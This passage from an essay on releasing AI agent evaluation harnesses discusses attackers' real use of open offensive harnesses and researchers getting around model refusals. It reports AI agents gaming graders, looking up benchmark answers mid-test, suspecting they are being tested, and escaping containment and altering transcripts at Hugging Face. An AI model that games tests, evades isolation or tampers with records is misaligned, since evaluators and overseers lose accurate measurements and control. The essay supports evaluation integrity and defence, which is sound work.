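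Happe and Cito doubt that the new ethics rules will change much, since authors can meet most of them by adding text. They want conferences to ask directly about release conditions and about help for defenders.

The checklist for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, has a different gap. It asks about safeguards for the release of "data or models that have a high risk for misuse", such as language models, image generators and scraped datasets. A harness is neither data nor a model. *BUILD-AND-FIND* (Lin, 2026) answered "not applicable" on this ground, because it released only benchmark artifacts and harness code. That was reasonable for Lin's harness, which tests how easily one coding agent can understand another's work. But a paper releasing an offensive harness could give the same answer for the same reason.

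Other parts of the NeurIPS checklist partly fill this gap. The question on broader impacts covers intentional misuse and lists defences and monitoring as possible mitigations. NeurIPS encourages authors to release code but doesn't let reviewers reject a paper for lacking it, unless the code is central to the contribution. The checklist's example of this exception is a new open-source benchmark, so code is hardest to withhold from evaluation papers.

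The law offers little further guidance. In 2013 the countries in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an export-control agreement, added intrusion software to their list of controlled items. Researchers and companies objected that this would obstruct ordinary security work, and the countries later narrowed the rule. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research, but Happe and colleagues think an open-source release might count as putting a system into service, which could end the exemption.

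### Confirmed attacks and claimed ones

Attackers have used openly released harnesses in real intrusions. An early example involves CyberStrikeAI, a security-testing platform that connects language models to more than 100 existing tools. Its developer made it public in November 2025. Between 11 January and 18 February 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker compromised more than 600 FortiGate firewalls in over 55 countries. Amazon detected the campaign and published an internet address the attacker had used.

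Team Cymru, a company that analyses internet traffic, then found CyberStrikeAI running at that address, according to The Hacker News' *Open-Source CyberStrikeAI Deployed in AI-Driven FortiGate Attacks Across 55 Countries* (2026). LeMagIT's *La campagne FortiGate augmentée par l’IA s’appuyait sur l’outil CyberStrikeAI* adds that the company saw traffic from the address to FortiGate devices. This is good evidence that the attacker used the tool, but it doesn't show which parts of the campaign depended on it.

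Team Cymru also counted 21 addresses running CyberStrikeAI between 20 January and 26 February. The count measures adoption rather than crime, since some operators may have been testing systems with permission.

Reports of confirmed use increased later in the year:

- **CyberStrikeAI:** TrendAI, a security company, linked the platform to activity against targets in Japan, according to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026).
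- **ARTEX:** The FBI warned in November 2026 that "a variety of malicious cyber actors" had used this open-source tool since August against finance, government, energy, healthcare and other sectors, as ABC News' *Open-source AI tool has been used to automate cyber intrusions* (2026) reports. Zorz (2026), in *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks*, describes findings by the security companies CrowdStrike and Kaspersky on Chinese-linked attackers who use ARTEX and CyberStrikeAI.
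- **Cairn:** Unit 42's *Attackers Use Autonomous AI to Target Semiconductor, Defense and Civil Society Sectors* (2026) attributes autonomous break-ins to attackers using this open-source agent framework. Unit 42 is the research group of Palo Alto Networks, a security company.
- **Hermes:** Happe and colleagues cite a July 2026 report of an attack on Thailand's Ministry of Finance that used this open-source harness.

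The evidence on HexStrike AI, another open-source harness, is weaker. In September 2025 the security company Check Point reported that people on criminal forums were discussing its use against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix products. These posts show interest, and some of the writers may have done what they claimed. But people on these forums also boast and advertise, so a post doesn't confirm an intrusion the way a victim's records or network traffic can.

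Even confirmed use doesn't reveal $\Delta$. The FBI said that some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged access in under three hours. Defenders need to know this, but the speed depends on the model, the harness and the victim's weaknesses.

The attacker in the FortiGate campaign could probably have compromised many of the same devices without CyberStrikeAI. According to Amazon's analysis, summarised in TechRadar's *Russian hacker uses multiple AI tools to break hundreds of firewalls*, the attacker had limited skills but used commercial AI services to write custom tools. These tools worked for their immediate purpose but failed in unusual cases. The campaign succeeded because the victims had basic security gaps, and the attacker often gave up on well-protected systems. But the unreliability of the custom tools also suggests that a maintained public harness can help attackers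 by giving them software that someone else has already debugged.

### Do defenders gain as much?

A common and plausible defence of publication is that it also helps the people who protect systems. In the 54-paper audit, 72% of papers mentioned the shortage of penetration testers or listed wider access to security testing as a benefit, and 15% mentioned preparing defenders. But only 31% told defenders how to protect themselves, and 7% gave advice specific to defending against AI attackers.

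Happe and colleagues cite Mozilla as a defender that has benefited from AI agents. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in Firefox in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 per month in 2025. It credits much of this increase to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic made available only to selected organisations. The example therefore shows that defenders can benefit from powerful agents without a public release.

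Restricting access can also hurt defenders. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face wanted to investigate with one of Anthropic's models, but the model's safeguards blocked the work. The company switched to an open-weight model instead. That case involved a model, but restricting access to a harness could leave a small company in the same position if nobody approved its application in time.

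Finding flaws also helps defenders only if someone has time to fix them. The maintainers of cURL, a networking tool in billions of devices, stopped paying rewards for vulnerability reports in early 2026, after AI-generated reports flooded the project and the share of valid submissions fell from about 15% to 5%. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day on good ones. An attacker needs only one flaw that the maintainers haven't fixed yet, so Happe and colleagues expect attackers to benefit more in the short term.

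The benefit to reviewers is more certain, because they need the harness to look for the faults described in earlier sections, such as a checker that had access to the hidden tests. But a handful of reviewers can inspect the code privately, so this is a reason to give them access, not necessarily to give it to everyone.

### Can model providers stop the misuse?

A harness can't do much without a model, so the provider of a hosted model has some control over how people use the harness. The provider can refuse harmful requests, monitor accounts and close them. These measures would make a published harness less useful to criminals without affecting readers who only want to inspect it.

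The safeguards are far from complete. Nine of the 54 papers (17%) reported getting around a model's refusals, and none mentioned telling the provider how it was done. In three more, the researchers chose models with weaker safeguards. The FortiGate attacker also used commercial services, including Claude and DeepSeek. But these are only the failures, and nobody outside the providers can count the attacks that a refusal or a closed account prevented, so the safeguards' true effect could be substantial.

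Provider controls do not apply to open-weight models that attackers run on their own machines. Happe and colleagues point out that most people's hardware limits them to small models, which are usually weaker than the best hosted ones. But small models can do well on narrow tasks, as Normann and colleagues showed by training one as a security agent. How much provider controls help therefore depends on the gap between hosted and open models on the task in question. An evaluator can measure that gap before release by running the harness with both a strong open-weight model and a hosted one.

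### Is it cheap to rebuild a harness?

If software can produce a good harness automatically, withholding one offers little protection. Researchers have built several systems that try to do this. They keep the model $m$ fixed and revise the harness $h$ to raise the expected score, which *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) writes as

$$\max_{h}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,\tau}\left[r(\tau, x)\right]$$

where $x$ is a task, $\tau$ is the agent's run on it and $r$ is the score.

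In *Meta-Harness* (2026), a coding agent searches for better harnesses. It reads the code, scores and run records of earlier harnesses, works out why they failed, and writes a new one. The system then tests the new harness and adds the results to the records for the next round. On TerminalBench-2, a set of command-line tasks, one harness found this way beat the hand-built Terminus-KIRA when both used Claude Opus 4.6. Another ranked first among agents that used Claude Haiku 4.5. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (2026) similarly uses run records to improve the parts of a coding harness.

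The approach also works in security. *CyberEvolver* (2026) started from a simple agent and let it revise its own harness after failed attempts, using four open-weight models on three security benchmarks. Giving the original agent 16 attempts per task instead of four raised the share of tasks solved at least once by only 1.4%. The evolved agents exceeded the 16-attempt result by 13.6% on average, and they consistently beat several harnesses designed by people. Unlike the three-copy design that David and Gervais tested, the evolved harnesses did more than add attempts.

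This is the strongest evidence that a capable attacker doesn't need anyone's published offensive harness. But there are several reasons to doubt that rebuilding is cheap for everyone:

- **Cost:** Each candidate has to attempt a whole set of tasks, which takes many model and tool calls, as *HarnessFlow* (2026) points out. According to *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), Meta-Harness can use up to 10 million tokens of diagnostic information per evaluation.
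- **Dependence on a strong model:** The Meta-Harness experiments used one coding agent, Claude Code, to write the new harnesses. Weaker agents might do much worse, and a hosted agent might refuse to build an offensive tool.
- **Limited gains on new tasks:** *SoL-Pi* (2026) cites a re-evaluation that found limited gains on tasks outside the search and warned of overstated improvements when the search and test tasks overlap. The same line of work, as *Automatic Harness Evolution for Hardware Design Verification* (2026) describes it, found that the changes often made agents more robust without consistently solving the remaining hard tasks.

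Li, Yang and colleagues saw a similar limit in their research benchmark. They let Claude Opus 4.8 revise a harness over four rounds, using three tasks about making systems faster. The new harness helped on other tasks of that kind and with another model, but it did not clearly help on unrelated kinds of tasks.

A search also needs a starting harness and a set of tasks that a program can score, and a complete evaluation release contains both. Cheap search therefore makes withholding one particular harness less useful, but it may make the rest of the package more valuable to an attacker. Evaluators worried about misuse should consider the tasks and the automatic grader as well as the prompts and the code.

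### The case for openness about capabilities

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who founded the Alignment Research Center, argued more broadly in *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities* (2023) that publishing information about what agents can and cannot do reduces the risks from powerful AI, even if it also attracts investment in the technology. He was referring to evaluation tasks, results and accounts of agents' strengths and weaknesses, as well as small improvements in agent design that evaluators could not easily separate from the results.

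Christiano gave two main reasons why faster progress on agents might not be harmful in itself. First, an agent that works through a series of readable steps is easier to supervise than a larger model that reaches the same ability internally. Second, if people neglect agents, a gap grows between what models could do in a good harness and what anyone has seen them do. When someone eventually closes that gap, capabilities jump suddenly and society has less time to prepare.

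The Cochise result fits the second reason well. An old harness became far more effective when new models arrived, and people who had followed its scores had more warning than people who had not. But the warning came from the published results. A government or company that trusts the evaluator can learn a lot about how quickly attacks are improving from a series of scores, without the code that produced them.

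The first reason is less convincing for criminal misuse, which was not Christiano's main concern. Readable steps help whoever supervises the agent, and if that person is an attacker, the steps make the attack easier to direct. The investment argument is also weaker now that developers spend heavily on agents. One more published harness probably does little to speed up the field, but it also does little to fill a gap that others have neglected.

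Happe and colleagues are more restrictive about offensive tools. They argue that researchers should follow the principle of doing no harm and withhold a tool that helps attackers much more than it helps defenders, though they acknowledge that this conflicts with a long tradition of full disclosure in security. They also ask authors to publish a safety review covering which actions the harness is designed to refuse, which ones it cannot reliably prevent, and how someone could misuse a modified copy.

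Christiano's argument and theirs mostly concern different material, so they conflict less than they first appear to. His applies best to scores, descriptions of failures and the general design of an agent, while theirs applies best to a working offensive harness that someone could run the same day. The harder cases fall in between, such as a detailed prompt or tool interface that a reader needs in order to understand the score but an attacker could copy. For those, the evaluator has to estimate $\Delta$, for example by checking whether a public harness already performs about as well with the same model. If one does, withholding the new harness mainly hurts readers who want to check the result.

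## Can publication spoil the benchmark?

A release can damage an evaluation even if nobody misuses the agent. Suppose the calendar benchmark's hidden test for the year 1900 became public and the agent's model learned it in training. The agent could then pass by remembering the test, and the score would no longer show whether it can find such errors itself. Researchers call it contamination when an agent gets information about the answers without using the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

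Publication can spoil a benchmark in four ways, which depend on different files. Besides contamination, a known grader or a recognisable test can distort a score.

| Route | Files that open it |
|---|---|
| Answers enter a model's training data | Tasks with answers, hidden tests, run records of solved tasks |
| An agent finds answers during a test | The same files, if the agent can reach them online or on the test machine |
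| A model recognises the test from its wording | Task text, task templates and other fixed prompts |
| Developers or agents exploit the grader | Grader code, and run records that show what passes |

Published run records can reveal a benchmark's answers, a risk that is easy to overlook. A record from the calendar agent includes the task, the checker's feedback about 1900 and the corrected code, so it reveals the answer even if the evaluator withholds the hidden tests. The harness alone reveals much less, because its templates, tool descriptions and retry limits are the same for every task and normally contain no answers. A model might still learn to recognise the templates.

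### Answers in the training data

OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because models had memorised some of the tasks. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the test behind this decision. GPT-5 questioned GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. For each task, GPT-5 had the description, the tests, the original fix and 15 turns to draw details out of the model. A judge model rated how much new information about the task each reply contained. Another judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away in the strongest cases.

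All three models reproduced the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. Claude reproduced a comment from the code word for word. Gemini produced the corrected validation rule and the line numbers of the change from a task's identifier alone. OpenAI gives no overall rate of memorised tasks, so the audit shows that contamination happened but not how many points it added to the scores.

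The audit also doesn't show how much of the contamination came from releasing the benchmark. SWE-bench takes its tasks from open-source projects, which had already published the bug reports and fixes. In one task, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description never mentioned. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 linked the parameter to version 4.1 of the web framework Django, a connection it could have learned from Django's release notes. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) suggests asking whether withholding the benchmark would have prevented the exposure, and in the `edit_only` case it would not have.

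### Answers found during a test

An agent with web access can find benchmark answers published after its model finished training. Anthropic found such cases in BrowseComp, a web-research benchmark, and corrected the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's test results. An improved detection method flagged 11 problems that a multi-agent version of Claude had solved in an unintended way. When Anthropic blocked the leaking pages and reran those problems, Claude still solved 8 of them, and its overall score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%.

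The correction was small because a leak raises the score only on tasks that the agent would otherwise have failed. If a share $q$ of all tasks leak, the agent solves every leaked task, and it would have solved a fraction $p$ of them anyway, the score rises by

$$q(1-p)$$

For Opus 4.6, $p$ was 8/11. Marking all 11 problems as failures would have cut the score by about 0.9 points instead of 0.24. Anthropic reports in Claude Sonnet 4.6's system card that the same check also flagged 11 problems for that model. Sonnet solved only 5 of them without the leaks, and its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. For the best single-agent scores, Anthropic marked the newly flagged solutions as wrong without rerunning them, which may have been too strict.

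Leaks are more common in older benchmarks with many copies online. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a web-research agent on six sets of medical questions. The agent opened pages containing both the question and its answer for about 24% of the questions in MedMCQA, and for between 1% and 8% in each of the other five sets. Exam-preparation sites and forums often repost such questions, so withholding the benchmark files would not have prevented all of these leaks.

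The paper's headline finding is that leakage can inflate scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to come from 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, an expert-level benchmark. The agent scored 24.8% on all of them and 20.8% on those where its searches returned no suspicious links. But a link could count as suspicious just because it led to a data-hosting or exam site. By the paper's count, the agent found an explicit answer to only three of the 149 questions, so copied answers could have added at most about 2 points. The rest of the gap may be due to differences between the questions.

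An agent can also get answers by downloading a newer version of the code. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST searched its evaluation logs and found agents that looked up later versions of the code on GitHub or installed them with a package manager. Agents succeeded this way in at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. In Cybench, a set of security challenges, agents searched the internet for walkthroughs and answers, and succeeded by doing so in at least 0.3% of logs.

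### Recognising the test

A model that recognises a benchmark might look up the answers, behave more carefully than usual or fail on purpose. Kapoor and colleagues found logs of the first behaviour. Some agents searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face instead of solving the task, which suggests they had identified the question as a likely benchmark item. On AssistantBench, a set of web-research tasks, the researchers found eight cases where an agent located the correct answer in the published dataset or a research paper. The logs don't show whether the question's wording, the surrounding instructions or a memory of the dataset prompted the search.

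A test of GPT-5.5 measured recognition more directly. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems, gave the model reason to believe that high scores might lead developers to remove some of its abilities or block its release. According to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026), in 52% of these samples the model's reasoning contained moderate or stronger signs that it suspected a test, versus 0% in the comparison versions. It still answered the questions correctly, so there was little evidence that it failed on purpose.

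The scenario itself drew attention to evaluation scores, so the model had a strong clue that did not depend on any published text. The result therefore shows that models can recognise tests, but not that releasing prompts makes recognition more likely. An evaluator could check for that effect by giving a model the same tasks in published and new wording and comparing how often it mentions a test in its reasoning.

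### Exploiting the grader

*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a system that has a coding agent look for ways to cheat a benchmark. It reads the benchmark's code, works out where the grader depends on something the agent controls, and writes an exploit that scores as high as possible without doing the tasks. The researchers ran it on ten agent benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and Terminal-Bench. It found 219 flaws, and its exploits got near-perfect scores on nine of the ten.

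Two kinds of flaw did the most damage. In some benchmarks, the agent and the grader shared an environment, so the agent could change how the grader worked. In others, the grader relied on output that the agent could alter. Either flaw can affect every task in a benchmark, whereas many of the 219 flaws affected only one task.

The researchers instructed BenchJack to cheat, so these results show that the scores are easy to fake, not that anyone on a leaderboard faked them. But agents sometimes exploit graders without such instructions. According to OpenAI, METR, an organisation that measures how long a task agents can complete, first estimated a time horizon of roughly 13 hours for GPT-5.4. After people reviewed the runs and excluded successes that exploited shortcuts, the estimate fell to about 6 hours, a far larger change than the BrowseComp corrections.

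Keeping the grader's code secret would make its flaws harder to find but would not remove them. BenchJack's exploits were limited to information and actions available to an agent during a normal evaluation, so an agent might discover some of the same flaws by experimenting. The code is probably more useful to a developer than to an agent, because a developer can study it for months and tune an agent to whatever the grader accepts.

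### Errors that outsiders found

Publication also lets other people find these problems. In early 2026, the developer IQuestLab claimed that its model IQuest-Coder-V1 scored 81.4% on SWE-bench Verified and released the run records. Readers traced part of the score to agents searching each project's version history. As a comment on Hacker News explains, the developer had not removed later changes from the repositories, so the agents could look up the fixes. Wang, Li and colleagues estimate that the agents copied roughly a quarter of their correct answers this way.

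IQuestLab reran the evaluation in the official environment and lowered the score to 76.2%, according to aicybr's blog review *IQuest-Coder-V1*. The first evaluation had used outdated container images that left the later changes accessible.

A quarter of 81.4% is about 20 points, but the score fell by only 5.2. By the formula above, the model would have solved about three-quarters of the affected tasks without copying. This estimate is rough because scores on this benchmark can vary by several points between identical runs. The original score was only slightly above the best results of the time, so readers would not have noticed the problem from the score alone.

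Kapoor and colleagues found a similar error in the official few-shot agent for τ-bench, a harness that includes worked examples in its prompt. After spending about $1,000 testing the agent, they used language models to search the run records for shortcuts and other problems, and discovered that the file of examples contained tasks from the test itself. They discarded all the results from this agent, so there is no corrected score.

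A harness usually contains no answers, but the one in the τ-bench case did. Keeping it private would have hidden the mistake without fixing it. Because both the examples and the test were public, anyone could have compared them before running the agent.

Public tasks also let people find graders that are too strict. OpenAI reviewed 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers examined each task, and 59.4% of the tasks had serious faults in their tests or descriptions. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests required implementation details that a correct solution didn't need. These faults lower scores, but Wang, Li and colleagues wrongly say they let incorrect solutions pass. The percentages apply only to the difficult tasks in the audit, not to all 500 in the benchmark.

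OpenAI tested SWE-bench Pro, found fewer and milder signs of memorisation, and recommended it as a replacement. But after a later audit, OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. A benchmark can therefore be less contaminated and still measure performance poorly.

Finding a flaw can also lead to a repair. Wang, Li and colleagues had a coding agent patch each benchmark, then used BenchJack to attack it again. After three rounds, BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in WebArena or OSWorld, and it could exploit fewer than 10% of tasks in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. Patches to SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench stopped the original exploits, but BenchJack soon found new ones. Those two benchmarks need a redesign that separates the agent from the grader. Another attacker might still find exploits that BenchJack missed, even in WebArena and OSWorld.

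Run records let readers check the evaluator's judgement about cheating too. For *OWE-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of long engineering tasks, language models read every run and people checked each suspected exploit. The released audit lists every deliberate attempt they found, with the recorded reward. It also lists 11 borderline cases that they did not count, with the run and step of each. A reader who would count any of these cases can look up the steps and recalculate the score.

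### What the defences stop

Evaluators can protect test material in several ways, but most of them work against only some of the four routes.

| Defence | What it stops | What it leaves open | Cost to a reader checking the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private task set | Copying of the benchmark's own tasks and answers | Knowledge from source material, flaws in the grader | Cannot inspect the tasks or look for faulty tests |
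| Encrypted answers | Collection of readable answers by web crawlers, accidental search results | Use by anyone who has the key | Has to obtain the key and decrypt the file |
| Marker strings | Training by developers who filter out marked files | Unmarked copies, developers who ignore the marker, web searches | Almost none |
| Delayed release | Copying before the release date | Copying afterwards | Cannot check the result while it is new |
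| Renewed tasks | Memorised answers to earlier tasks | Familiar patterns, flaws in a grader that stays the same | Needs the old tasks to check old scores, which may not be comparable with new ones |
| Blocked network access | Web searches during the test | Memorised answers, answers on the test machine | Needs stored copies of any online material the tasks require |

Angulo and colleagues point out that private task sets prevent only one kind of contamination. A model may still have read the documents used to write the tasks, learned about an outcome it is supposed to predict, or practised on many tasks with the same pattern. A private set would not have stopped GPT-5.2 from learning about `edit_only`, but it would have prevented outsiders from finding the strict tests.

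Encryption and marker strings add little work for readers. A marker string, or canary string, is unusual text added to a file so that developers can identify the file and exclude it from training. OpenAI recommends password protection for datasets and strict filtering of marked files, but it does not measure how well either works. If the evaluator posts the key beside the encrypted file so that readers can check the contents, an agent that can run code could decrypt the file too. A marker string works only if every copy of the file keeps it and every developer excludes marked files.

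Some evaluators refresh their tasks with a program that generates variations from a starting number, called a seed. *OWE-Bench* counts trying a generator's private seeds as an exploit, because an agent that can run the generator can reproduce the hidden test if it finds the right seed. An evaluator who releases a generator should therefore keep the test seeds secret and choose them from a range too large to search.

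Blocking the network works well for tasks that don't need it, if the evaluator also removes answers from the test machine. In the IQuestLab case, the fixes were in the project history on the machine, so blocking the network would not have stopped the copying. Angulo and colleagues cite work by Gupta and colleagues in which restricting access to later changes lowered measured performance. Evaluators cannot block the network for BrowseComp because the task is to search the web. Anthropic has to block individual pages instead, and its first detection method missed some leaks.

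Isolation can also fail. In the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents escaped the environment meant to contain them. Angulo and colleagues note that accounts differ on whether the break-in gave the agents an answer key, but the investigators found altered transcripts. An evaluator therefore needs a separate record of network activity that the agent cannot edit.

Reviewing run records for leaked answers is easier with the correct solutions. NIST recommends distributing solutions in a consistent, machine-readable format so that language models can help with the review. It suggests sharing them only on request, or making them harder to collect automatically, to keep them out of training data and away from agents. If solutions are shared only on request, readers need the evaluator's approval to use them to check for copied answers.

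A benchmark's creators cannot guarantee that later scores will be free of leaks, because an agent may find an answer in one run and miss it in the next. Angulo and colleagues therefore propose that evaluators report contamination checks with each score and write "unknown" where they could not check. They reviewed 41 evaluation documents and found that none addressed all five of their contamination types. The two people who coded the documents often disagreed about which questions applied, so the more detailed reporting rates are rough estimates.

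## What can be released when the whole harness cannot?

Evaluators withhold material for five main reasons: misuse, damage to the test, trade secrecy, personal data and licences. Each reason usually applies to only some of the files, so a developer who gives one reason for withholding the entire package is probably withholding too much. If a company sold the calendar agent as a product, for example, trade secrecy might justify withholding the checker's prompt and the routing code, but not the retry limits on the harness card or the number of attempts per task.

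### Which reason covers which file

| Material | Usual reasons to withhold it | What the evaluator can release instead |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts and tool descriptions | Trade secrecy, misuse | A digest for everyone and the text for approved reviewers |
| Orchestration code | Trade secrecy, misuse | A transition table with every limit, and the code for an inspector |
| Passwords, access keys, browser sessions | Misuse | A placeholder that shows where each one belongs |
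| Tasks, answers and hidden tests | Damage to the test, licences | The format and some examples now, the rest when the test retires |
| Documents behind the tasks | Licences, trade secrecy, personal data | Links to the originals, or invented documents of the same kind |
| Run records | Damage to the test, personal data, misuse | Redacted records, with the status, time and cost of every attempt |
| Pass or fail for each attempt | Rarely any | A table with neutral task numbers |
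| Harness card and totals | Rarely any | The full document |

An evaluator can release some files and withhold others only if the files are separate. *ForeSci* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents judge where AI research is heading, divides its release into four packages. One contains the tasks and documents that an agent may see, another the hidden answers and grading scripts, a third the tools that built the benchmark, and the last the run manifests and file checksums. *ForeSci* releases all four, but an evaluator with the same layout could withhold the answers without changing the other packages.

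Licences also apply file by file. *MedEvoEval* (2026), a benchmark of simulated doctors, includes 700 case records derived from an existing set of Chinese medical exam questions. The release keeps that set's licence and copyright notice and lists the terms for every other component. The models run on a commercial cloud service, so anyone repeating the runs has to accept that company's terms separately. If the questions' licence had forbidden copying, the evaluator could still have released the harness and instructions for obtaining the questions.

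Readers cannot check a score using only the least sensitive file if the score depends on the others. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested system prompts written for particular scientific professions. The prompts are public at a fixed commit, but the harness, grading scripts, task samples, outputs and transcripts are not. As the paper acknowledges, readers cannot regenerate or audit its estimates. Someone could test the idea by running the prompts in another harness, but that would not verify the published numbers.

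### Redacted records and published totals

Each redaction should leave a visible mark, such as "customer name removed", so readers can tell a redacted field from one the harness never recorded. An evaluator can also publish some records more completely than others. Masters and colleagues published full or one-step traces for 17 entries and only partial views for four.

Zhong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *An Executable Benchmarking Suite for Tool-Using Agents*, made redaction the default. Their suite runs agents on web, coding and small browser tasks. The public release includes the code and task manifests, but it omits access keys, cookies, raw browser sessions and unredacted request logs, or replaces them with hashes and notes on what is missing. Inside the suite, the record of each action includes hashes of the prompt, the model's raw reply and the action that the software extracted from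 that reply. Readers can use such hashes to check whether two steps had the same prompt, but not to see what the prompt contained.

The release also accounts for runs that the paper does not use. Of 2,114 indexed rows, 930 support the paper's main claims. Of the other 1,184, 913 lacked a mark identifying them as evidence for the paper, and 271 were stress tests without the required labels. These counts make it harder to drop an awkward result unnoticed, but readers would need the excluded rows themselves to judge whether the researchers applied the labels fairly.

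Some evaluators publish only totals. In *ChromaFlow*, Mittal (2026) tested an agent on 53 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant work such as searching the web and reading files. He reported that the original configuration solved 29 tasks and a version with more planning and recovery steps solved 27. He withheld the task text, answers, predictions and traces to protect the benchmark, and only outlined the proprietary parts of the orchestration.

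Mittal also reports how individual tasks moved between the two runs, without identifying them:

- 23 were correct in both runs,
- 20 were wrong in both,
- 6 went from correct to wrong,
- 4 went from wrong to correct.

These four numbers add up to 53 and reproduce both scores. They also allow a simple significance test. If the new configuration made no difference, each of the ten tasks that changed would be equally likely to move in either direction. The chance of a split at least as uneven as six to four is then

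$$1 - \frac{\binom{10}{5}}{2^{10}} = 1 - \frac{252}{1024} \approx 0.75$$

Mittal is right that the extra orchestration brought no visible gain, but a loss of two tasks is very weak evidence that the orchestration lowered accuracy. A reader can conclude this without seeing any of the questions.

Readers need the logs to check other claims. The number of error traces rose from 62 to 141, which Mittal interprets as a sign that the new configuration was less stable. One repeated fault could have caused most of the increase, and he acknowledges that the count depends on how much the software logs and how it words errors. He also argues that others can use his release to audit the aggregate claims. They can check that the totals are consistent, but they would need the predictions and the correct answers to check whether results marked "correct" were scored properly. Mittal kept the run directories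 frozen, so an outside evaluator could still check the scoring.

He withheld the traces to protect the test, but trade secrecy is the only reason for withholding the orchestration code, since a general harness normally contains no test answers.

### A description in place of the code

Dhanyamraju, Raghav and Lee (2026) faced a stricter limit in *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* because their benchmark came from internal work at SAP, a business software company. They compared two systems that coordinate specialist agents. One plans a graph of calls in advance, and the other uses a loop known as ReAct to choose each call after the previous one returns its result. The benchmark's 208 scenarios cover business processes such as arranging repairs or closing the monthly accounts.

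Dhanyamraju and colleagues published the prompts for both systems, the grading prompt, the scenario format with examples, a cleaned list of the specialist agents, and the metric definitions. They withheld SAP's user stories and workflow specifications, the full instructions for the simulated specialists, and the implementation code, because these could disclose proprietary product information. They aim for what they call structural and methodological reproducibility. Another team can build a comparable benchmark and run the same kinds of system, but cannot expect the same numbers.

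This much material is enough to test some of the claims about the design. For example, the paper gives the formula that ranks waiting tasks. With the default weights, it is

$$\text{score} = b\left(1 + 0.1 \times \max\left(0,\ \frac{a}{\bar{a}} - 1\right)\right) + 0.5\,p$$

Here $b$ is 1, 2 or 3 for low, medium or high priority, $a$ is how long the task has waited, $\bar{a}$ is the average wait in the queue, and $p$ is the fraction of the task already done. Dhanyamraju and colleagues explain that the waiting bonus keeps low-priority tasks from waiting forever.

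A newly arrived high-priority task scores 3. For an unstarted low-priority task to pass it, $a/\bar{a}$ has to exceed 21. In a queue of $n$ tasks, no task can have waited more than $n$ times the average, so the low-priority task cannot pass in a queue of 21 tasks or fewer. With the default weights, a steady flow of high-priority tasks could therefore hold up a low-priority one indefinitely. A reader can find this weakness from the formula alone, but would need the code to check whether the software followed the formula.

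The missing code matters more for the main comparison. In one type of scenario, a specialist gives an incomplete answer and the system has to notice and ask again. With 200 specialists to choose from, ReAct's answers were 59% complete (give or take about 27 points) and the planned graph's were 32% complete (give or take about 30). Dhanyamraju and colleagues caution that the two systems also differ in how they find specialists and recover from errors, so the gap may come from these details rather than the general designs. If another team wrote its own versions and got the opposite result, it could not tell whether its code or its scenarios caused the difference. Releasing the code with a few invented scenarios would have helped, if SAP could have removed the product details from the code.

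### Gated and delayed release

A gated release gives material only to people who have been vetted or have accepted conditions. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (Hou, Hou and colleagues, 2026), a security study of agents that use tools, combines public and gated material in a staged release. The harness and the rules for judging success are public, and verified researchers can obtain the executable prompts and traces, but nobody outside the project receives the credentials.

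Any reader can therefore examine how the study scored its runs. In the study's own benchmark, a run counts as a success only if the record of executed actions confirms it, whatever the agent claims, and crashes count as failures. Readers need approval to check that the prompts and traces produced the published rates. The paper also prints a few transcripts as examples, so readers can see some of them without approval, but not the full collection.

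If developers decide who gets gated access, they can turn away the reviewers most likely to find a mistake. Gated access is more credible if developers publish the approval criteria and a deadline for answering requests, let someone else decide, and allow approved reviewers to publish unfavourable findings.

Delayed release works best when the reason for withholding something is temporary, such as a vendor needing a month to repair a flaw or a competition ending in December. It is less suitable for a trade secret, which may stay valuable for years. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) plans to release its evaluation framework, attack tests and configuration instructions after acceptance, although it judges that the tests would help defenders more than attackers. The delay therefore doesn't protect anyone from the tests, and it prevents readers of the preprint from checking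 the results.

A paper may also never be accepted, so a promise to release files "after acceptance" may never take effect. A calendar date is a firmer promise, especially if the evaluator deposits the files with a library or another third party that will release them on that date.

### Substitutes and hosted agents

A developer who can't release the full harness can publish a simpler one and report its score separately. Suppose the calendar agent scores 62% with its proprietary checker and 55% in a public version without it. Readers can inspect the public version, reproduce the 55% and use that version to compare models. The extra 7 points remain a claim by the developer that readers can't verify. Printing only the 62% next to a link to the public version would mislead readers, because the linked code did not produce that score.

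The developer has to measure the simpler version's score, because the gap between it and the full harness's score can be negligible, as it was on average in Liu and Han's coding tests, or very large, as it was on ARC-AGI-3.

*MedEvoEval* supplies both its research runner and a separate lightweight example. A demonstration like this lets readers see how the pieces fit together, but it is not a substitute for the full harness because its results would provide little evidence about the published ones.

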